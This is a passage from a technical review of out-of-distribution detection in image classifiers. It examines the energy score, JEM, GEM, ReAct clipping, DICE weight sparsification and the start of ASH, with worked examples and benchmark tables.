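The formula comes from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. Their joint energy-based model, JEM, treats e^{f_y(x)}/Z as the joint density of an image x and a label y. Summing over the labels gives e^{S(x)}/Z. They then train the network to make this density fit the data, using the fact that the joint density splits into two parts:

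$$\log p_\theta(x, y) = \log p_\theta(x) + \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Cross-entropy trains the label part, as in any classifier. For the image part, each update raises S on real images and lowers it on images sampled from the model. The sampler starts from random noise or a stored earlier sample and takes 20 steps. Each step changes the pixels to raise S and adds a little noise. If the model gives high scores to images unlike the training data, the sampler tends to produce them, and the update then lowers their scores.

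An ordinary classifier is trained without this correction. Liu and colleagues avoid it because it takes a lot of computation and is unstable. Grathwohl and colleagues needed about 36 hours on one GPU to train each model, and training diverged so regularly that they had to restart runs with lower learning rates or more regularisation. But the correction is the only part of JEM's training that directly fits S(x) to the density of images.

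### Cross-entropy does not determine the score

Adding the same quantity c(x) to every logit of an image leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged, and therefore also the cross-entropy loss. The energy score, however, changes by c(x):

$$S_{\text{new}}(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x) + c(x)} = S(x) + c(x)$$

Grathwohl and colleagues call this an extra degree of freedom in the logits, and JEM uses it to represent the density.

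Because of this freedom, an ordinary classifier can have the same loss whether its energy score is a good detector or a useless one. With c(x) = −S(x), every image has a score of 0 and AUROC is 50%. With c(x) = −2S(x), every score changes sign, so an AUROC of 91% becomes 9%. All of these classifiers make the same predictions with the same confidence.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give an example with ordinary-looking logits. They assume that the classes are equally common and that each forms a Gaussian cluster with the same covariance. In one dimension, two such classes could have means 2 and −2 and variance 1. The logits −½(x − 2)² and −½(x + 2)², which are based on squared distance, give the correct class probabilities. Adding the same shift, c(x) = ½x², to both produces the linear logits 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, which give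 the same probabilities.

| x | Distance logits | Energy score | Linear logits | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2, −2 | −1.31 | −2, −2 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 0, −8 | 0.00 | 2, −6 | 2.00 |
| 10 | −32, −72 | −32.00 | 18, −22 | 18.00 |

With the distance logits, the energy score equals the log density plus a constant. The point x = 10 lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, and its density is about e^{−32} times the density at x = 2. With the linear logits, however, x = 10 has the highest score of the three points.

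No choice of last-layer weights would fully solve the problem. The logits are linear in the features, and the log-sum-exp of linear functions is convex, so it can't rise and then fall along a straight line through feature space. The density of a Gaussian cluster rises and then falls along any line through its mean, so the energy score can follow such a density over at most part of the feature space.

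### What one training step does to the score

Cross-entropy allows any common shift, but gradient descent may still favour some scores over others. To see which, treat an image's K logits as numbers that training can change freely. As before, a gradient step of size η raises the correct logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit by ηp_j. The energy score responds to a small change in logit j in proportion to p_j, so for a small step

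$$\Delta S \approx \eta \left( p_y - \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^2 \right)$$

If the predicted probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their squares sum to 0.54. The score changes by +0.16η if the first class is correct, −0.34η if the second is and −0.44η if the third is. The sum of squares never exceeds the largest probability, so to this approximation a step never lowers the score of an image that the network classifies correctly. A step usually lowers the score of a misclassified image, even though it is also an ID image.

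Suppose 100 training images all have these probabilities, and 70 belong to the first class, 20 to the second and 10 to the third. In units of η, the changes in their scores add up to 70 × 0.16 − 20 × 0.34 − 10 × 0.44 = 0. Training therefore produces no net change in the scores of images whose labels are as uncertain as the network predicts, however common those images are. It keeps raising the score of a rarer kind of image with an unmistakable label. The score thus depends heavily on how clearly an image belongs to one class, which is different from how often such images occur.

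There is a further complication, because a step on free logits leaves their mean where it was. If all images had the same mean logit m, the energy score would be

$$S(x) = m - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p(i \mid x)$$

In that case, the score would depend only on the class probabilities, which describe which label fits an image and contain no direct information about how probable the image is. Real networks don't fit this case exactly, but their ID and OOD images often have similar mean logits, so the formula may be a fair approximation. The energy score could still beat the softmax score, which uses only the largest of these probabilities.

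A real network cannot set each image's logits independently, because all images share the same weights. A training step that raises the score of one truck image also raises the scores of other images with similar features, including some OOD images. The calculation therefore gives some reason to expect that images with features that training has tied strongly to one class will tend to score high. Whether OOD images lack those features depends on the architecture, the training data and the OOD images.

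Fine-tuning with outliers restricts the common shift, because the energy loss contains S(x) itself. A reviewer of Liu et al.'s paper suggested that the squared penalties keep the energies within bounds and so act as a kind of normalisation. But these penalties are zero once a network satisfies both margins, so they don't train it to score common ID images above rare ones.

### Inputs that the score can miss

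Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that such networks almost always make confident predictions far from the training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function Vx + a. If we multiply an image x by a growing factor α, the scaled image eventually stays in one region, where its logits are αVx + a. The gap between the two largest logits then almost always grows without limit, and the softmax score approaches 1.

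Liu and colleagues cite this result against the softmax score, but it also affects the energy score. Suppose the entries of Vx for two classes are 3 and 1, ignoring the constant a. At α = 10 the logits are 30 and 10, so the softmax score is close to 1, and the energy score is about 30 and keeps growing with α. If the entries are −1 and −3 instead, the logits are −10 and −30. The softmax score is still close to 1, but the energy score is about −10, so an energy threshold would flag this input. The energy score therefore avoids the problem only when every entry is negative. This is probably uncommon, because training the last layer hardly changes the mean logit, and the K logits can't all fall if their mean stays steady.

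Pixel values have a fixed range, so no real image can be arbitrarily far from the training data, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* also notes. For images, the theorem mainly shows that the architecture does not force scores down as inputs become less like that data. Hein and colleagues propose training the network to have low confidence far from the data. According to the survey, their stronger variant requires low confidence both at each sampled input and at the nearby point where confidence is highest.

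**Different features with the same logits.** *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) examines the last linear layer. If two images have feature vectors that differ by δ, their logits for class k differ by w_k · δ, where w_k is the weight vector for that class. When this product is zero for every class, δ lies in the null space of the layer, and the two images have identical logits and energy scores, however large δ is. For example, with two classes whose weights are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the feature vectors (5, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 9) have the same score.

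A layer with m features and K classes has a null space of at least m − K dimensions, which is 502 for a ResNet-18 with 512 features trained on CIFAR-10's 10 classes. The energy score can also barely change along some directions outside the null space. A difference δ along the direction that the layer stretches least, among those orthogonal to the null space, changes the score by at most σ_min times the length of δ, where σ_min is the layer's smallest nonzero singular value. The softmax score and the maximum logit have the same weakness because they also use only the logits.

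To fix this, Isaac-Medina and colleagues add a linear layer before the last one to reduce the number of features. They also add a penalty proportional to 1/σ_min to the training loss. They test both changes on networks trained with synthetic outliers, so neither the baselines nor the remedy is post hoc. VOS and FFS generate outliers as feature vectors, while Dream-OOD generates them as images with Stable Diffusion. The table shows average FPR95 with the extra layer but without the penalty. In these results, the extra layer leaves as many features as classes, which removes the last layer's null space.

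| ID data | Training method | Null space before | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VOS | 118 | 33.30% | 37.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | FFS | 118 | 33.96% | 38.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | VOS | 28 | 72.44% | 73.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | FFS | 28 | 72.59% | 70.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dream-OOD | 412 | 50.96% | 42.77% |
| ImageNet-100 | Dream-OOD | 412 | 39.98% | 35.60% |

(The paper gives 18 dimensions for the CIFAR-100 networks with 128 features, but 128 − 100 is 28.)

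Removing the null space clearly improved detection in both Dream-OOD networks but worsened it in both CIFAR-10 networks. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that 10 features are too few for VOS and FFS to generate useful outliers. A milder reduction to 96 features lowered VOS's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 29.89%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 25.48%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty alone raised FPR95 to 65.90%, perhaps because it disturbed a last layer that was already trained. Combining the penalty with the extra layer gave an FPR95 of 35.93%, slightly worse than the layer alone, but a better AUROC (93.12% against 92.64%). All runs used a single random seed, and the CIFAR results are the best of several penalty weights, so the smaller differences may be noise.

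The explanation also has a problem, because two consecutive linear layers amount to one linear map, and any linear map from 512 features to 100 logits has a null space of at least 412 dimensions. The extra layer moves the null space one step earlier in the network without removing it. If the layer improves detection, the reason is probably its effect on how the rest of the network trains. The algebra shows that the score would miss OOD images that differed from ID images mainly along the null space, but not that real OOD images differ this way.

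**Deliberately altered images.** Small changes to an image, chosen to influence a particular network, can change its logits and so raise or lower the energy score. An attacker could in principle make an OOD image pass or get an ID image flagged. The usual test sets contain only unaltered images, so a low FPR95 on them is no evidence of resistance to attack. Training the density may help somewhat. Grathwohl and colleagues found that JEM's class predictions were considerably more robust to such changes than a standard classifier's, but less robust than the best dedicated defences for many sizes of change. They did not test whether an attacker could move the detection score.

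### Would a real density detect better?

One defense of the energy score is that it doesn't have to be a density to be useful. A score can separate ID from OOD images well even if it ranks the ID images quite differently than their density would.

A perfect density estimate might also be a poor detector. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose the training distribution drew each number independently from a standard normal distribution. The density would be highest where every number is zero, which we can picture as a uniform grey image. Its log density would be 1,536 higher than that of an average sample. But practically every sample would be noise at a distance of about 55 (the square root of 3,072) from the grey image, so a density threshold would accept an image that the distribution almost never produces. Grathwohl and colleagues call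 the region where samples do fall the typical set. They suggest that one reason likelihood may fail in high dimensions is that a region can have high density but contain little of the total probability.

Similarly, Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2018 that trained generative models can give OOD images higher densities than ID images. The most striking example in the results of Grathwohl and colleagues is Glow, a normalizing flow (a type of model that computes exact densities). When they trained it on CIFAR-10 and used its log density as the score, AUROC on house numbers was 0.05, so the model nearly always gave a house number a higher density than a CIFAR-10 image. The table compares several scores with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. IGEBM is an earlier energy-based model, and the last row comes from Liu and colleagues.

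| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, log density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| IGEBM, log density | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| JEM, log density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, gradient of log density | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JEM, softmax score | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

JEM's log density is its energy score minus a constant, so the third and last rows use the same formula for ranking. A reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues asked why the formula worked so much better in a network that had never learned a density. The networks differ in other ways, including JEM's lack of batch normalisation, and JEM's sampler only approximates the model's distribution. The comparison therefore can't show that density training harms the score. But the network trained to learn a density did worse on all three sets, which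 is hard to reconcile with the view that the energy score works because it approximates a density.

JEM's density was also its weakest score, doing worse on every dataset than both the softmax score and the gradient score. Grathwohl and colleagues designed the gradient score with the typical set in mind. It measures how sharply the log density changes around an image, and a steep change suggests that the image is OOD.

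*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, a master's thesis (Elflein, 2021), tested energy-based models as density estimators on tabular data and images. On most datasets, they did not inherently outperform other density estimators at OOD detection. The thesis also summarises possible explanations from earlier work: background statistics and image complexity strongly affect an image's likelihood, and normalizing flows learn low-level features that many image datasets share. A model can then give a high density to an image of a house number because its edges and smooth areas are easy to predict, even if the model's training data contained no digits.

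### Guarantees under Gaussian assumptions

No proof in this literature shows that the energy score of an ordinary trained classifier follows the density of its inputs. Morteza and Li prove something narrower for a modified score called GEM. They keep the log-sum-exp but replace each logit with a distance in feature space:

$$f_k(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(h(x) - u_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - u_k)$$

Here u_k is the mean feature vector of class k and Σ is the covariance shared by all classes, both estimated from the training images. If the features of each class are Gaussian with this covariance and the classes are equally common, GEM equals the log density of the features plus a constant, so thresholding GEM gives the same decisions as thresholding the true feature density. If the classes are not equally common, the same holds after weighting each class by its frequency.

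The guarantee applies to features, so two images with the same features get the same score even if one is much more probable. But GEM uses the whole feature vector, so it can detect differences between features along the null space of the last layer.

A second theorem describes when OOD images get low scores. It adds the assumption that OOD features also form a single Gaussian cluster, with the same covariance Σ and a mean μ_out. Let α_k be half the distance from μ_out to the mean of class k, measured in standard deviations. The average of e^{GEM} over OOD images is then at most

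$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \left(1 - P_{\text{out}}(\alpha_k)\right) + e^{-\alpha_k^2/2} \right]$$

where P_out(α) is the share of OOD features within a distance α of their mean. Both terms approach zero as the OOD cluster moves away from all the classes.

The bound is weak at realistic feature dimensions. In 512 dimensions, nearly all OOD feature vectors lie about 22.6 (√512) standard deviations from their mean. P_out(α) is close to zero until α reaches roughly that value, so the class means must be about 45 standard deviations from the OOD mean before the bound becomes useful. At shorter distances the bound is close to K, which e^{GEM} can never exceed. The theorem also bounds only the average score, which doesn't by itself determine FPR95 or AUROC.

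Morteza and Li therefore also ran simulations with Gaussian data. FPR95 fell as the OOD cluster moved farther from the in-distribution data. At a fixed distance of 10 standard deviations, it rose as features increased from 100 to 1,000 and as classes increased from 10 to 100. The effect of adding classes agrees with the poorer results on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although real datasets differ in more than their number of classes.

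On real images, they tested GEM with a WideResNet and the six OOD sets that Liu and colleagues used:

| ID data | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 33.01% | 91.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 36.96% | 93.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | GEM | 37.21% | 93.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 73.60% | 79.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 57.01% | 82.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | GEM | 57.03% | 82.67% |

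GEM beats the energy score by 16.57 points of FPR95 on CIFAR-100, the paper's main empirical result. The null space is unlikely to explain this improvement, because for the same network it is larger with 10 classes than with 100, yet GEM has a worse FPR95 than the energy score on CIFAR-10.

The improvement also comes almost entirely from measuring distances in feature space, not from matching the density. The Mahalanobis detector uses only the nearest class mean, and Morteza and Li prove that, under their assumptions, it does not follow the density. It still performs almost identically to GEM on these test sets, because GEM's log-sum-exp is always close to its largest term, which comes from the nearest class mean.

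## Why does clipping large activations help?

A few unusually large penultimate activations can give an OOD image a high energy score. Sun and colleagues studied these activations in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet images, all 2,048 units had nearly the same mean activation and spread. On iNaturalist's plant images, the means varied widely between units, and a few were far larger than the rest. Images from SUN, Places and Textures produced the same pattern. Their method, ReAct (short for "rectified activations"), therefore caps every activation before the last layer computes the logits.

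### The cut-off and how to choose it

ReAct replaces any activation above a cut-off c with c itself:

$$\bar{h}_j(x) = \min(h_j(x),\, c)$$

With c = 1, the activations 0.4, 0.9, 6.0 and 0.2 become 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.2. The last layer computes the logits from these clipped values, and the energy score follows from the logits as before. The same c applies to every unit and every image.

The cut-off c is the p-th percentile of the activations on ID data, so at p = 90, clipping leaves 90% of ID activations unchanged. To choose p without real OOD images, Sun and colleagues generated noise images, drawing each pixel value from a standard normal distribution. They tried seven percentiles and chose 90, which gave the lowest FPR95 against the noise. Noise also causes very large activations in this network, so it is a sensible stand-in for OOD images that do the same, but perhaps not for other OOD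 images.

On the four real OOD sets, the same percentile also came out best:

| Percentile p | Cut-off c | FPR95 | AUROC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | none | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08% | 92.05% | 72.91% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
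| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% | 1.22% |

Clipping at the 99th percentile (p = 99) changes only 1% of ID activations but achieves about half of the total improvement in FPR95. This fits the idea that a small number of very large activations cause much of the detection error. Detection gets much worse below p = 80, and at p = 65 it is worse than with no clipping. At p = 10, about 90% of the ID activations are clipped to 0.06, so the last layer receives almost the same input for every image.

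A system can avoid the 1.33-point loss of accuracy at p = 90 by using the clipped activations only for detection and computing the class prediction from the original ones. This requires running only the last layer a second time.

### How much detection improves

With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, clipping produced large gains on three of the four OOD sets. Each cell gives the energy score's result on the ResNet-50 without clipping, then with it.

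| OOD set | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72% → 20.38% | 89.95% → 96.22% |
| SUN | 59.26% → 24.20% | 85.89% → 94.20% |
| Places | 64.92% → 33.85% | 82.86% → 91.58% |
| Textures | 53.72% → 47.30% | 85.99% → 89.80% |
| Average | 58.41% → 31.43% | 86.17% → 92.95% |

ODIN, the best of the earlier methods in this comparison, had an average FPR95 of 56.48%. On MobileNet-v2, a small network suitable for phones, clipping reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 62.39% to 45.02%.

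ReAct also works with other scores. On ImageNet, it lowered the softmax score's FPR95 from 66.95% to 58.28% and ODIN's from 56.48% to 44.10%. The energy score gained the most, perhaps because clipping works partly by reducing the logits' absolute size, which softmax discards.

Clipping helps much less on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-18, it lowered FPR95 from 35.60% to 32.91% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.93% to 59.61% on CIFAR-100. On LSUN-Crop, the easiest of the six out-of-distribution sets for the CIFAR-10 network, clipping raised FPR95 from 10.19% to 16.99%. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) reports practically no change for a DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10, from 26.55% to 26.45%.

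Results also vary between ImageNet networks. *VRA* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) reports that clipping reduced FPR95 on a ResNetv2-101 only from 71.03% to 67.30%, and lowered AUROC on Textures by about 5 points. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports that on the OpenOOD sets, which include near-OOD images, clipping raised a ResNet-50's average AUROC from 84.03% to 87.15%, less than half of the original improvement. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell slightly, from 90.00% to 89.31%.

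The effect of clipping depends on where in the network it is applied. Sun and colleagues also tried clipping after each of the ResNet-50's three earlier blocks. FPR95 was 84.83% after the first block, 76.25% after the second and 63.87% after the third, all worse than with no clipping. They explain that early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which look much the same in ID and OOD images.

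This may help explain a negative result in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025). That paper clipped the feature map before the last max-pooling layer of a VGG-13 and a ResNet-18, at the 90th percentile. Clipping raised the average AUGRC, a risk measure for which lower is better, for all nine scores on both networks. On CIFAR-100, however, it moved some scores into the best-performing group.

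### Why OOD activations lose more

Sun and colleagues support ReAct with a calculation of how much clipping lowers the average activation. They model an ID activation as a rectified Gaussian, which is a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ whose negative values are set to zero. In their model, the distribution of an OOD activation peaks at the same μ but can be wider and skewed. A parameter ε controls the skew. At ε = 0 the distribution is symmetric before rectification, and a negative ε lengthens the right tail, which makes large activations more common.

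The average reduction from clipping at c is

$$\mathbb{E}[h - \bar{h}] = (1-\varepsilon)^2 \sigma\, \phi(a) - (1-\varepsilon)(c-\mu)\,[1 - \Phi(a)], \qquad a = \frac{c-\mu}{(1-\varepsilon)\sigma}$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For an ID activation with μ = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and c = 1, a is 1. The reduction is 0.5 × 0.242 − 0.5 × 0.159, or about 0.04. The table shows what happens when we change the spread and the skew.

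| σ | ε | Share above c | Mean before clipping | Mean after clipping | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (ID) | 16% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 33% | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 31% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% | 1.18 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

More spread and more skew each increase the reduction, and together they make it more than ten times the ID value. The real OOD activations showed both properties, so under this model we have good reason to expect clipping to affect OOD images more than ID images.

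But the model isn't enough to explain why ID images end up with higher scores. In the last row, the mean OOD activation is still 0.70 after clipping, compared with 0.50 for ID. If the score depended only on total activation, these OOD images would still score higher than the ID images. The score also depends on which units are active and how the last layer weights them.

### From activations to logits

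The paper then argues that because clipping reduces activations more on OOD images than on ID images, it also reduces the logits more. Suppose clipping lowers the mean activation of every unit by δ more on OOD images. The mean logit of class k then falls by an extra δ times the sum of that class's weights. This helps only if the sum is positive, since a negative sum makes the OOD logit fall by less than the ID logit, or rise.

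Sun and colleagues assume that the sum is positive for every class "without loss of generality". Their reason is that we can add a positive constant a to all the weights without changing the softmax probabilities or the predicted class. This is true, but the constant does change the energy score:

$$S_{\text{new}}(x) = S(x) + a \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j(x)$$

In a ResNet-50, adding 0.1 to every weight raises an image's score by 204.8 times its mean activation. If two images' mean activations differ by 0.01, the gap between their scores changes by about 2. The assumption therefore loses generality for the energy score, because the argument applies to a different detector from the one in the main experiments.

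An ordinary last layer probably doesn't satisfy the assumption either. The sum of the class weight vectors usually starts close to zero and hardly changes during training, so the weight sums of the K classes can't all be clearly positive. Sun and colleagues note that the assumption is sufficient but not necessary and that their experiments don't require it. They also report that ReAct still helped after they added a constant to the weights. The proof therefore doesn't explain the experimental results, although those results still hold.

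A simpler argument works without this assumption. If a unit has an activation of 6 and weights of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 for three classes, and everything else contributes 2 to each logit, then the logits are 5, 0.2 and 0.8, and the energy score is 5.02. Clipping the activation to 1 changes the logits to 2.5, 1.7 and 1.8 and lowers the score to 3.17, although the mean logit is still 2.

Clipping lowers the energy score because the score mostly follows the largest logit. If a unit has a positive weight for at least one class, a large enough activation raises that class's logit. An OOD image with a few such activations can therefore get a high score without otherwise resembling any class. Clipping also reduces some activations in ID images, but their scores typically depend less on extreme values, if the activation patterns above are a good guide.

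### Other arguments for clipping

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, look instead at how clipping affects ID images. Extreme feature values are rare in training, so the classifier may handle them poorly even in ID images. These values make ID scores more variable, so a detector that must accept 95% of ID images needs a lower threshold, which admits more OOD images.

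BATS clips features at both ends, a set number of standard deviations from the mean. It gets the mean and standard deviation from the network's batch normalization layers, so it doesn't need to process the training set again. For a normally distributed feature, clipping at two standard deviations leaves 92% of the variance, and clipping at one leaves 52%.

Clipping also shifts the mean, and Zhu and colleagues describe choosing the cut-off as a trade-off between variance and this bias. For the upper cut-off, their formula for the shift is the same as the ID reduction in ReAct's analysis. The shift is 0.008σ when the cut-off is two standard deviations above the mean, 0.083σ at one and 0.399σ at zero. The bias grows quickly as the cut-off approaches the mean, which fits the collapse in ReAct's performance when the cut-off is set at a low percentile.

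Xu and colleagues asked whether some other function would do better than a cap. They looked for a function g that makes the mean ID activation exceed the mean OOD activation by as much as possible while changing ID activations as little as possible. The best trade-off changes an activation z by

$$g^*(z) - z = \lambda \cdot \frac{p_{\text{in}}(z) - p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}$$

Here p_in and p_out are the densities of ID and OOD activations at the value z, and λ sets how much change to allow. With λ = 0.5, an activation value that is three times as common in OOD data as in ID data decreases by 1, and one that is half as common increases by 0.25.

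In histograms for ImageNet and several OOD sets, this rule reduced large activations, as ReAct does. It also reduced very small ones, which ReAct leaves alone but the later method ASH removes. Clipping therefore partly matches the function that is best by this criterion. But the criterion considers only average activations and, like the rectified-Gaussian model, ignores the last layer's weights. The formula also requires the OOD density, which is unknown in practice.

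In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025) derive a similar shape by a different method. They search for the function that makes the ID and OOD distributions as different as possible, with a penalty for keeping information that doesn't help to tell them apart. With a strong penalty, the best function flattened out at large values, much like clipping, for all three OOD distributions they tried, including one with heavy tails. With a weaker penalty, it could turn downwards, giving the largest activations lower values than moderate ones.

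In experiments, stronger penalties worked better on noisier OOD sets. Clipping may therefore work best on noisy OOD data, although the derivation assumes that in-distribution activations are Gaussian and that units are independent.

### Is batch normalization the cause?

None of these arguments explains why OOD images cause such large activations. Sun and colleagues suggest that the cause is batch normalization (BatchNorm), which most convolutional networks use to keep activations in a steady range. During training, the network stores each unit's mean and variance over the ID data. At test time, it subtracts the stored mean, divides by the stored standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

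Suppose a unit has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on ID data, but a mean of 5 on some OOD set. Before the learned scale and shift, BatchNorm turns a value of 5 into (5 − 2)/0.5 = 6, which ID images almost never reach. Using the OOD set's own mean instead would give 0.

Sun and colleagues tested this by recomputing the statistics on a batch of OOD images, which they call an oracle because a real detector wouldn't know which images are OOD. The large activations disappeared, and AUROC rose well above ReAct's on three of the four sets:

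| OOD set | Energy score | With ReAct | With OOD statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95% | 96.22% | 99.59% |
| SUN | 85.89% | 94.20% | 99.09% |
| Places | 82.86% | 91.58% | 98.32% |
| Textures | 85.99% | 89.80% | 91.43% |

(The paper's oracle table swaps the labels of SUN and Places relative to its main results. The labels here follow the main results.)

The experiment shows that mismatched statistics contribute to the large activations. The AUROC values are harder to interpret, because the ID and OOD images effectively pass through two different networks. AUROC would also rise if the recomputed statistics lowered the score of any image, ID or OOD. Scoring ID images with the OOD statistics as well would have been a useful control.

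BatchNorm also can't be the whole cause, because networks without it show the same problem. GroupNorm normalizes each image using that image's own statistics, and WeightNorm rescales the weights, so neither relies on stored averages over ID images. Sun and colleagues found similarly erratic OOD activations in ImageNet networks trained with these methods, and clipping helped in both:

| Normalization | FPR95 without ReAct | FPR95 with ReAct | AUROC without ReAct | AUROC with ReAct |
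|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchNorm | 58.41% | 31.43% | 86.17% | 92.95% |
| GroupNorm | 66.28% | 51.58% | 85.38% | 87.48% |
| WeightNorm | 50.34% | 26.80% | 87.62% | 93.76% |

Clipping lowers FPR95 by 23.54 points with WeightNorm, nearly as much as the 26.98 points with BatchNorm, so a cause not specific to BatchNorm probably contributes. Sun and colleagues suggest that all these networks adapt to ID data in training, so nothing keeps their activations in the usual range on other inputs.

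### DICE removes weights instead

Sun and Li limit noisy contributions to the logits in a different way. Their method, DICE (short for "directed sparsification"), leaves the activations alone and drops most of the last layer's weights. It has three steps:

1. For each unit and each class, multiply the weight by the unit's activation and average the product over the ID training images. This is the unit's mean contribution to that class.
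2. Rank all the contributions and keep the weights with the largest ones. Set the rest to zero.
3. Compute the logits and the energy score with the remaining weights.

If a unit has a mean activation of 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.6 for two classes, its mean contributions are 0.4 and −0.3. DICE would drop the second weight before the first, even though the two are similar in size. It drops the same weights for every test image. DICE removes 70% of the weights on ImageNet and 90% on CIFAR, and Sun and Li again chose these settings using Gaussian noise.

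One proposed explanation is that removing weights reduces the variance of the logits. A logit is a sum of contributions, and if these are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances, so leaving some out makes the logit less variable. OOD images tend to produce noisy contributions from units that matter little for a class. Without these contributions, OOD logits should be less likely to reach high values by chance.

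But lower variance can't be the full explanation, because removing any weights at random would also reduce it. The choice of weights makes a huge difference, as this comparison on ImageNet shows, with 70% removed in each case:

| What is removed | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 76.28% | 76.55% |
| Random units | 83.91% | 64.98% |
| Smallest weights | 52.81% | 87.08% |
| Units with the smallest weight vectors | 90.80% | 49.15% |
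| Smallest mean contributions (DICE) | 34.75% | 90.77% |

The ordinary energy score, with nothing removed, has an FPR95 of 58.41%, so only two of the five rules improve on it. A useful rule must also preserve what makes ID logits high. DICE did this on CIFAR-100, where the gap between the average largest logits of ID and OOD images was 6.67 without DICE and between 7.28 and 8.04 when DICE removed 10% to 90% of the weights.

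On ImageNet, most of DICE's benefit comes from the first weights it removes. Removing only the 10% with the lowest contributions reduces FPR95 to 40.25%, achieving about three quarters of the improvement from removing 70%. These contributions are the most negative ones, and Sun and Li observe that they vary especially strongly on OOD images. FPR95 hardly changes between 30% and 70%, so the exact percentage matters less than the choice of percentile in ReAct.

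DICE alone was slightly worse than ReAct on ImageNet, but the combination had the best average FPR95:

| OOD set | ReAct | DICE | DICE + ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 20.38% | 25.63% | 18.64% |
| SUN | 24.20% | 35.15% | 25.45% |
| Places | 33.85% | 46.49% | 36.86% |
| Textures | 47.30% | 31.72% | 28.07% |
| Average | 31.43% | 34.75% | 27.25% |

Adding DICE to ReAct improves the average by 4.18 points (the paper's text reports 5.78). Nearly all of the improvement comes from Textures, and results on both scene sets get slightly worse. Average AUROC rises only from 92.95% to 93.40%. The combination is therefore most useful if the expected OOD images resemble textures.

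On CIFAR-100, DICE clearly outperformed the energy score, with an average FPR95 of 49.72% compared with 68.45% for a DenseNet-101. Sun and Li give an average of 62.27% for ReAct, but their results for the six OOD sets average 65.86%, which Xu and colleagues also report. DICE's lead over ReAct is therefore about 16 points, instead of the 12.55 in Sun and Li's paper.

Later tests on other OOD sets and networks were much less favourable to DICE. Guglielmo and Masana compared it with the plain energy score on eight pairs of dataset and network, and DICE had a lower AUROC on seven. The difference was tiny for the ImageNet ResNet-50 (83.80% against 84.03%) but large for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (82.27% against 90.00%). On EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network for ImageNet, DICE reduced AUROC from 76.76% to 43.32%, which is worse than chance, while ReAct raised it to 84.27%.

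## How can ASH discard most activations and detect better?

ReAct caps the largest penultimate activations and leaves the small ones alone. ASH, short for "activation shaping", instead sets most of each image's activations to zero and keeps only the largest. Its two best variants then raise the sum of the remaining activations. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) nevertheless report that these two variants have a lower average FPR95 than ReAct on every network where they compared the methods.

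### The three variants

All three variants of ASH begin by pruning. They find the p-th percentile t of one image's activations and set every activation below t to zero. With p = 90, ASH keeps about 205 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 activations. The cut-off t differs from image to image, but the share kept is always the same.

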